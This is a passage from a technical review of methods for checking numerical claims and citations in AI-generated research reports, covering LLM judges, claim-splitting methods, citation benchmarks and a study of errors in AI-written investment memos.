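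When a sentence has two citations, an audit needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Nomad's factuality score takes the best one, ALCE reads the sources together, and Onweller and colleagues score each pair of sentence and source separately. In this table, both claims are correct:

| Rule | "Alder earned more than Birch", citing each company's report | "Revenue rose 8%", citing the annual report and an irrelevant page |
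|---|---|---|
| The best source counts | Partial support at most | Pass |
| The judge reads all sources together | Pass | Pass |
| Each source gets its own verdict | Two failures | One pass and one failure |

Accepting a claim when the judge finds support in any one of its sources also gives a false claim more chances to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a claim from any one source 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. A false claim with five citations then has a 41% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁵). Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads one page may make the same mistake on a similar one, so the actual increase would be smaller. Having the judge read all the sources together avoids these repeated chances but gives it more figures to consider at once.

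### Two prompts for the same claim

The simplest prompt asks for nothing but a verdict:

> Here are a claim and a passage from the source it cites. Is the claim supported by the passage? Answer "yes" or "no".

For the false revenue claim, the right answer is "no", but a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show how the judge read the sentence.

A longer prompt can make the judge write out each figure's binding before it decides:

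> Here are a claim and a passage from the source it cites.
>
> 1. Copy each figure in the claim. Name its entity, measure, period, unit and scope.
> 2. Find the same figure in the passage, allowing for rounding and unit conversion. Copy the words around it and name the same five things. Write "not stated" for anything the passage leaves out.
> 3. If the figure is missing, try to calculate it from figures in the passage that describe the right things. Show the calculation.
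> 4. List every part that differs between the claim and the passage.
> 5. Answer "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown".

A correct answer for the false claim would look like this:

The claim is that revenue grew 15% in 2025. The passage reads "Active users rose 15%" for the same year, so the figure matches but the measure differs. Neither the claim nor the passage states the entity or scope. The passage gives revenue growth as 8%, so the verdict is "contradicted".

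An editor can see from this answer what to correct. The answer also shows that neither text names the company. If the link led to another company's report, every part except the measure would still agree. The program should therefore also give the judge the source's title and enough of the generated report to identify the company.

Like other checkers that fill in records, the judge may still describe the 15% as revenue growth in both texts. Asking the judge to describe the passage's figures in a separate request, before it sees the claim, keeps the claim's wording from influencing its description.

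### SEVA's part-by-part comparison

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give this kind of itemised answer. The model pairs parts of the claim with parts of the source and marks each pair as a match, a mismatch or not found. It then gives its reasoning, a verdict and its confidence. For an unsupported claim, it also suggests a correction and assigns one of six error types: numerical exaggeration, reversed negation, inflated scope, shifted time, substituted entity or fabrication.

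SEVA's list of error types does not include using the wrong measure. SEVA might call the false revenue claim a numerical exaggeration, because 15 is more than 8, or a substituted entity, because revenue has replaced users. The first label suggests changing the number, and the second suggests changing the subject.

Matching part by part also works only if the parts are large enough:

| How the judge divides the claim | Closest words in the source | Result |
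|---|---|---|
| "Revenue" | "revenue" | match |
| "rose 15%" | "rose 15%" | match |
| "in 2025" | "in 2025" | match |
| "Revenue rose 15%", as one part | "revenue rose 8%" | mismatch |

When the claim is split into three pieces, each piece matches the source even though the whole claim is false, so the comparison has to keep the figure together with what it measures.

SEVA's training rewarded more than the right verdict. Each answer earned points for its format *F*, its pairing of claim and source *A*, its reasoning *C*, its verdict *L* and its diagnosis *D*, all between 0 and 1:

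> reward = 0.10*F* + 0.30*A* + 0.30*C* + 0.15*L* + 0.15*D* + confidence adjustment

The adjustment adds as much as 0.15 for a confident correct verdict and subtracts as much as 0.10 for a confident wrong one. Yuan and colleagues chose this scheme because training stalled when only a correct verdict earned points. The method learns by comparing eight answers to the same question, and under that rule most of them scored zero, which left little to compare.

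Under this scheme, an answer with good reasoning and a wrong verdict earns about 0.63, while a correct verdict with poor reasoning earns about 0.28. After training, SEVA scored 0.997 out of 1 for pairing claim and source, but its verdicts reached an F1 of only 69.0 out of 100 on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with sources. So a model's success at pairing a claim with its source is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

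GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored 69.8 when answering in the same format. Two checkers that return only a yes-or-no verdict did better. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 81.2, and ClearCheck scored about 84. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since SEVA was trained on about 5,000 examples and MiniCheck on 57,000. The models also differ in size, so we can't tell from this comparison whether writing out the parts helps or hurts.

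Yuan and colleagues do not score numerical claims separately, but while training a larger version, they measured an accuracy of 42% for substituted entities and 78% for fabrications. In other tests, too, a detail attached to the wrong thing is harder to catch than an invented one.

### Audits of cited reports

Early audits of deep research systems, which search the web and write long cited reports, gave fairly reassuring results. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) used a judge to check whether cited pages supported the claims. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's system to 94% for Claude with web search. But that check assumed the cited pages could be retrieved. In DRACO, a later test of 100 tasks based on real use of the search service Perplexity, the best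 system reached only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

Onweller and colleagues separated three questions that a single citation score can conflate: whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. They tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the sentence is correct.

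A claim that failed the fact check may still be true, because the judge had to reject any claim that the page contradicted or didn't mention, and any it was uncertain about. It judged facts, numbers and dates together, so the results don't show how many of the failures involved a figure.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, measured something similar with 150 everyday research tasks based on trending topics. They report how consistently claims agreed with their cited sources, again without a separate result for numbers. Three models appear in both studies:

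| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported (Onweller and colleagues) | Claims consistent with sources (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.4 comes last of the three in one study and first in the other. The studies used different questions, search tools and judging instructions, and the published results don't show which difference matters most. Neither percentage is a fixed property of the model, and the models are no longer the leading ones.

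Han and colleagues also checked whether the sources were reliable. For OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 86% of claims were consistent with their sources, but only 55% of the sources were accurate.

In a further test, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could use its search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations passed the fact check. This fell to 46% with a limit of 10 and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58% over the full range. At every limit, the links still worked and the sources were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources, which would produce misattributed numbers. But a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more difficult claims, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

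Reporting a separate error rate for sentences that contain figures would require a large sample. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checks about 200 sentences for each component of three open-source research systems, after discarding sentences that need no citation. At a 20% error rate, the margin of error for 200 sentences is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. If only 50 of them contain a figure, the margin for those is about 11 points. The true margins are wider because sentences from the same report tend to share errors.

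### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also give the right figure with the right meaning and cite the wrong place for it. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a contract lists hourly rates for five optional extra years. GPT-5.4 correctly gave $170 for a technical lead in the first of them, but the price table it cited shows $145. A judge that only compared the model's answer with the correct one would pass it, but a reader who followed the citation would think the figure was wrong.

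CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages. Models must mark their evidence with a box on the page. The main score counts an answer only if its evidence is also good:

> score = 1 if answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0

A judge rates the answer and the relevance of its evidence from 0 to 5. Recall is the share of the essential evidence that the model's boxes cover closely enough. Here are the results for three models, with answer ratings converted to a scale of 100:

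| Model | Average answer rating | Answer and evidence both good |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The answers are about equally good, but the evidence varies in quality. Badly drawn boxes explained only 1% to 5% of the failures in the models that Ma and colleagues analysed. Citing the wrong page, or the wrong paragraph or table on the right page, explained 35% to 52%. Most of the other failures were wrong answers. Halving the number of pixels in the images cut one open model's score from 22.5% to 11.8%.

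Ma and colleagues report results separately for 207 quantitative questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both the answer and the evidence right on 82.6% of these, compared with 76.0% overall. Ma and colleagues suggest that questions requiring calculation have clearer evidence than others. The category includes only these questions, so it leaves out numerical claims in answers to other kinds of question.

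### Errors that don't involve numbers

In ordinary documents, wrong numbers may be a small part of the problem. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. One of the researchers checked every sentence of the 40 responses by hand.

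Twelve responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Most errors were overconfident interpretations, such as describing an article as written for a general audience with no basis in the article, or presenting a senator's opinion as fact.

The researchers' classification has a category for misstated numbers, but they give no separate rate for numerical claims. They say that the tools did not misstate numbers. This is weak evidence about financial reports, because the study covered only 40 responses on a mainly legal subject. But the finding does show that checking only the figures would have missed most of the errors in these responses. A claim such as "Revenue rose 8%, a sign of strong management" gets the number right, but the annual report's sentence does not mention management.

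### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

A judge can accept a number with a wrong digit. In *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted 11777 as the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, when the correct code is 11779. The test involved answering questions from memory, and the paper doesn't say that the judge saw a source. A judge given the correct code has a much easier task, so the example mainly shows why a judge should not rely on memory.

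Rejecting a correctly rounded number is the opposite error. Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, had a model write claims from statistics published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Two judges, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, then compared each claim with its data. At first, Llama 3.3 often marked a claim as false if it contained any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. These are the verdicts after the change:

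| | Llama 3.3: true | Llama 3.3: false | Llama 3.3: not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3: true** | 87,517 | 579 | 4,695 |
| **Qwen3: false** | 4,679 | 441 | 339 |
| **Qwen3: not enough information** | 1,683 | 33 | 3,914 |

Llama 3.3 accepted 86% of the 5,459 claims that Qwen3 labeled false. Devasier and colleagues found that most of Qwen3's rejections were due to minor rounding, which they had allowed when the claims were written.

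The two judges gave the same verdict on 88% of the claims, but both accepted about nine claims in ten, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.38 when calculated from the table. The rate of agreement between judges is therefore a poor sign of reliability when nearly all the claims are correct.

"Allow minor rounding" is also a vague instruction. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker uses a clearer rule, accepting a figure only if the source's figure rounds to it. Once the judge has identified which two figures to compare, an ordinary program can apply this rule more reliably than a language model can.

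### Agreement with people

Most published comparisons between judges and people cover all kinds of claim together. Han and colleagues tested four candidate judges, which matched expert verdicts on factual accuracy 91.7% to 94.5% of the time. They chose Gemini 3 Flash, which matched 94.2% of the time and cost less than a fifth as much as the most accurate judge. They relied on spot checks for this comparison because people find it hard to verify every fact in a long report.

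Ma and colleagues compared the judges' average ratings with those of experts on 200 samples. The judges' averages were within 0.16 points of the experts' on a five-point scale, with no statistically significant difference. But similar averages don't show that judges and experts agreed on individual answers, since a judge that is too generous half the time and too harsh the other half can have the right average.

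Devasier and colleagues come closer to testing judges on numerical claims. A native speaker reviewed 143 English claims that both judges had accepted and rated 87% of them as good. Some of the other 13% may have been rated down for awkward wording rather than factual errors, so the judges' error rate could be below 13%. Nobody reviewed the rejected claims in the same way, so the check doesn't show how many good claims the judges wrongly rejected.

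### Nearly perfect on one test, 40% wrong on another

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost perfectly on Zhang's benchmark of quantity errors, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 40% of the misattributed numbers in the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied. Neither study ran its judges on the other's data, so any explanation for the gap is an interpretation.

The evidence the judge reads probably explains part of the difference. In the benchmark, it reads one complete sentence from a scientific paper, and the sentence normally makes clear what its numbers describe. For the agents' papers, it reads three entries from large result files and has to decide whether a vague label matches the claim closely enough, and "yes" is often a reasonable guess.

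The errors also differ in origin. A language model was instructed to write the benchmark's errors, and many of them change the value or add something that a judge can notice is missing from the source sentence. The errors in the agents' papers arose naturally. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all the numbers that the annotators couldn't find in the files, which suggests that the difficulty is in judging what a matching number means. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to plant errors in large result files and collect natural errors from single sentences.

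Some of the gap comes from how the two studies measure performance. On Alfaqeeh and colleagues' 129 test claims, the judge's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.93 for traceable claims, not far below the 0.96 and 0.98 that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored for correct summaries on the benchmark. But the judge also accepted nearly a third of the untraceable claims.

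## From single claims to a verdict on a whole report

To judge a whole report, a program splits the text into claims, checks each one and combines the verdicts. The result can mislead even if every verdict is right, because splitting can change what a claim means and averaging can hide a serious error.

### Claims that lose their context

Suppose a model writes two sentences about the invented company:

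> Revenue reached $540 million in 2025. It rose 15%.

A program that splits this text by sentence gets "It rose 15%" as its second claim. According to the annual report, active users rose 15%. A judge that sees only the second claim can reasonably accept it, since nothing ties "it" to revenue. The program has therefore not tested the text's false claim that revenue rose 15%.

Correct text can fail in the same way. A program might extract "Alder's subscription revenue was $310 million" from "Alder's subscription revenue reached $340 million in 2025, up from $310 million". Without its year, the extracted claim seems to contradict the 2025 figure.

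*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has annotators sort extracted facts into three kinds, which also suit numerical claims:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks information that a reader needs to interpret it | "It rose 15%." |
| Complete | Makes one claim with all its essential context | "Revenue rose 15% in 2025." |
| Compound | Makes several distinct claims | "Revenue rose 15% to $540 million in 2025." |

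The complete example is still false, but a judge now has the words it needs to reject it.

How often claims lose their context depends on the text. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, marked down claims that relied on phrases such as "the method" or "Figure 1". Three extraction programs scored only 0.33 to 0.52 out of 1 for self-contained claims. A manual check in *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, found problems in only 11 of 120 splits. Five slightly changed the meaning and two left a reference unresolved. Correcting the 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. A bad split therefore barely affects an average, but it can still lead a checker to accept a false revenue figure.

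### Putting the context back

One remedy is to give the extracting model more text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lets the model read up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, and tells it to keep the modifiers that identify an event, such as its time and place. From the two sentences above, it should extract "Revenue rose 15% in 2025". Human raters preferred its lists of claims to those of SAFE, an earlier method, in 93% of comparisons, but they judged whether the claims were checkable, not whether the final verdicts were right.

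Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test for whether missing context matters. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the original claim lacked important context. "It rose 15%" fails this test because the annual report supports it but contradicts the fuller version, "Revenue rose 15% in 2025".

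They applied the test to four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, using answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Verdicts that change with added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
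| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

The last column adds up the two kinds of changed verdict in the Google Search results. Some verdicts changed because a vaguer claim brought up different web pages, which can't happen when the source is fixed. The methods differ much more in how much they extract. VeriScore missed over 40% of the checkable details, so a report could score high on it with many figures untested. All four methods ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

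Claimify also sets a sentence aside if the context doesn't make its meaning clear. For example, "Alder and Birch earned $560 million from subscriptions in 2025" could mean their combined revenue, which is correct ($340 million plus $220 million), or $560 million each, which is wrong. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also excludes ambiguous statements, and the one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model answer that it can't supply the context. These approaches avoid guessing but leave some sentences unchecked.

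A model that extracts claims can also add the wrong context or correct an error without marking the change. To prevent corrections, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. Claimify puts inferred words in brackets, as in "[Revenue] rose 15% [in 2025]", so an editor can see which words the program added.

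### Checking a fragment with its context

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, give the judge both the short claim and a version with context, and ask it to verify only the short one. They compared this with other ways of splitting and checking the same set of biographies by 12 language models:

| What the judge receives | Average share supported |
|---|---|
| Short claims only | 33.0% |
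| Short claims, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Claims rewritten to include context | 46.0% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences, with those sentences as context | 61.5% |

The text is the same in every row, yet the score nearly doubles. The study doesn't compare these scores with human verdicts, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. The judge was also a small Llama model that is long out of date.

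With a joint method that writes each claim with and without context at once, adding the context changed about 19% of the verdicts. Most changed from false to true, often after a name replaced a pronoun. But "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" was judged true until the program added the sitcom's name, *The Matt Payne Show*. Like "It rose 15%", the short claim was probably true of something else.

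Added context can also cause a true claim to be rejected. The judge accepted "He began his wrestling career" but rejected a version that misidentified the wrestler, Fuerza Guerrera, as another man. When it was given both versions and checked only the short one, it accepted the claim again.

### Keeping a number and its qualifiers together

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each claim as a basic fact with separate qualifiers. In one example, the basic fact is that France's population is 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year, 2026, and the exclusion of overseas departments. The judge receives all three parts together but can mark which one is wrong.

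This preserves the figure's meaning, but the scoring is lenient. Each part counts as one unit, so the population claim would still score two out of three if only its year were wrong. A wrong year can make a whole numerical claim false, so an editor should count the claim as one error.

Short claims may not need splitting. Liu and colleagues tested this on the ClearFacts set, with evidence already supplied. With their largest Qwen model as the judge, checking claims whole gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, the lead over TriQua grew to about four points. Splitting mainly caused the judge to reject supported claims, because a whole claim failed if any piece of it was rejected.

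### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

Even a small error rate can affect a large share of reports. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write memos on 30 public companies over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. Each agent wrote 360 memos of 900 to 1,200 words, plus a table of key figures. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash.

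For each memo, the agent could use only official material from the company and quarter the memo covered, such as the company's filing and earnings release. The researchers' program then extracted 77,272 claims from the 1,440 memos and checked them against the same material.

Before using a passage as evidence, the program checks that it matches the claim on company, reporting period, definition of the measure, accounting basis, scope, units and version of the source. It can't use a full-year figure to check a quarterly one, or a company's adjusted profit to check its profit under standard accounting rules.

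A mismatch alone doesn't refute a claim. To refute "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", the program would need the revenue growth figure of 8%, because the growth in users isn't evidence about revenue. If the source gave no figure for revenue growth, the claim would normally be marked "unverified". The count of refuted claims can therefore miss misattributed numbers.

| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
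|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Verified | 47.37% | 37.27% | 45.79% | 44.04% |
| Partially verified | 26.56% | 42.48% | 35.46% | 37.44% |
| Unverified | 5.19% | 10.57% | 7.92% | 6.71% |
| Not a factual claim | 19.11% | 8.40% | 9.67% | 10.62% |
| Refuted | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
| **Memos with a refuted claim** | **36.94%** | **40.56%** | **40.28%** | **41.11%** |
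| Refuted claims per affected memo | 3.02 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, but roughly four memos in ten contained at least one refuted claim. Codex had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of memos containing one.

### Why errors cluster

The formula for chance matches also works for errors. If each of a memo's *n* claims is independently wrong with probability *p*, then

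> P(at least one wrong claim) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For Codex, *p* is 0.0177 and *n* is 63.2, which gives 1 − 0.9823<sup>63.2</sup>, or about 68%. The actual share was 36.94%. Differences in memo length don't explain the gap, because the formula would give 55% even if every memo had contained only 45 claims, the fewest in any Codex memo.

So Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos. In 25 of its memos, the program refuted six or more claims, while no other agent had more than one such memo. The formula predicts 47% for Claude, 43% for DeepSeek and 47% for Qwen, much closer to the observed shares, so their errors clustered less.

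Repetition partly explains Codex's higher refuted share. Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on Home Depot, the US home improvement chain, it made this mistake about comparable sales growth (growth excluding effects such as newly opened stores) in three sections, and each instance counted as a separate claim. Without the 132 statements, Codex's refuted share would be 1.19%, about the same as DeepSeek's and Qwen's.

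### What kinds of errors the memos contained

The refuted claims fall into three classes:

| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect value | 245 | 180 | 179 | 170 |
| Incorrect growth calculation | 25 | 49 | 25 | 56 |
| Wrongly described as not disclosed | 132 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Incorrect values make up 73% of the errors. This category covers both miscopied figures and accurate figures for the wrong period or measure, so the study can't show how many of the errors were misattributed numbers.

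An investment practitioner also read some of the memos closely and found four recurring patterns:

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The memo describes something outside the reporting period | Presenting a later event as an established fact |
| Unit | The source has the figure, but the memo gets its value or direction wrong | Reporting growth with the wrong sign |
| Context | The agent takes information from the wrong place in the right document | Swapping two adjacent rows of a forecast table |
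| Concept | The memo treats two different measures as the same | Confusing operating cash flow with free cash flow |

The last two patterns can easily produce misattributed numbers. "Unit" is a confusing name because most of its examples are wrong values. The practitioner didn't count the patterns or review Qwen's memos.

### How far to trust the labels

Luo and colleagues reviewed 200 refuted claims by hand and confirmed the label for 188 (94%). If the wrong labels are spread at random, correcting them would lower the share of affected memos by at most about 2.5 percentage points. A separate review of 500 extracted claims found that all had kept their intended meaning.

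There is no comparable evidence on errors that the program missed. The paper describes an audit of the "verified" labels but leaves placeholders where the results should be. It does, however, list all 47 claims from the Home Depot memo, and Home Depot's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the earnings release that the program used:

| Claim in the quarterly memo | Program's label | In the earnings release |
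|---|---|---|
| Comparable sales growth was not disclosed | Refuted | It was 0.8% |
| Sales per retail square foot were $556.90 | Refuted twice, partially verified once | $556.90 for the quarter |
| The average purchase was $89.11 | Unverified | $89.11 for the quarter |
| Operating cash flow was $19.8 billion | Verified | $19.8 billion for the full year |

Only the first label is right. The program may have compared the $556.90 with the full-year figure, $599.92, since Luo and colleagues found that it sometimes made this kind of mistake. It also repeated the wrong label, so some of the clustering could come from the checker.

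The program passed the cash flow claim even though its number is misattributed. The memo lists it for the "current" period beside quarterly sales, but it covers the whole year. In the section on the latest quarter, the memo also gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, although the company's total sales for the quarter were $39.7 billion. That must be a full-year figure too, yet the program labelled the claim "partially verified". One memo isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the refuted count can wrongly include some claims and miss others.

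### What to report beside the average

An average hardly changes when a long report contains one bad error. VeriScore is the F1 of two measures: the share of claims that are supported, and whether the text makes enough supported claims. With *S* supported claims out of *C*, and a target of *K*, these are

> precision = *S*/*C*
>
> recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

If 62 of a report's 63 claims are supported and the target is 50 supported claims, the score is 0.992. The score is the same whether the unsupported claim is a harmless detail or the headline revenue figure. The method is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

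A report score should also give the share of claims checked. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data over time, checks at most ten claims per report. If a 63-claim memo contains one error, a random sample of ten has only a 16% chance of including it. The score should also count claims without citations separately, instead of giving them partial marks as Nomad's score does. It should do the same for claims that the program can't check, such as the 37% of Claude's claims that NumTrace left unscored, and for questions that a model declines to answer.

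The verdict on a report also depends on how undecided claims are counted. For VeriScore, people checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into "unsupported", as MiniCheck does, so 45% of the claims counted as unsupported although only 3% were contradicted.

Finally, the score should give the number of serious errors, with repeated errors listed together. Two invented reports show why:

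| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 60 | 60 |
| Claims checked | 60 | 20 |
| Supported | 54 | 18 |
| Undecided | 5 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 2 |
| Supported share of checked claims | 90% | 90% |
| Serious errors found | 0 | 1, in the opening summary |

Both reports score 90%, but Report B has a serious error and 40 unchecked claims. Deciding which errors are serious takes judgement, and most studies avoid doing so. Luo and colleagues count every refuted claim equally. *DealsFlow* (2026), which tests an AI system for assessing start-ups, also doesn't rate severity. In its 20 reports, 84.2% of the 240 cited claims were fully supported, but 14 reports needed at least one correction.

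Some of those corrections added important issues that the reports had left out, which checking the existing claims could not have found. The Home Depot memo has a similar gap. Its summary correctly says that quarterly sales rose 14.1%, but doesn't mention that the quarter had 14 weeks, up from 13 the year before. Home Depot estimated that the extra week added about $2.5 billion in sales. Without it, growth would have been about 7%.
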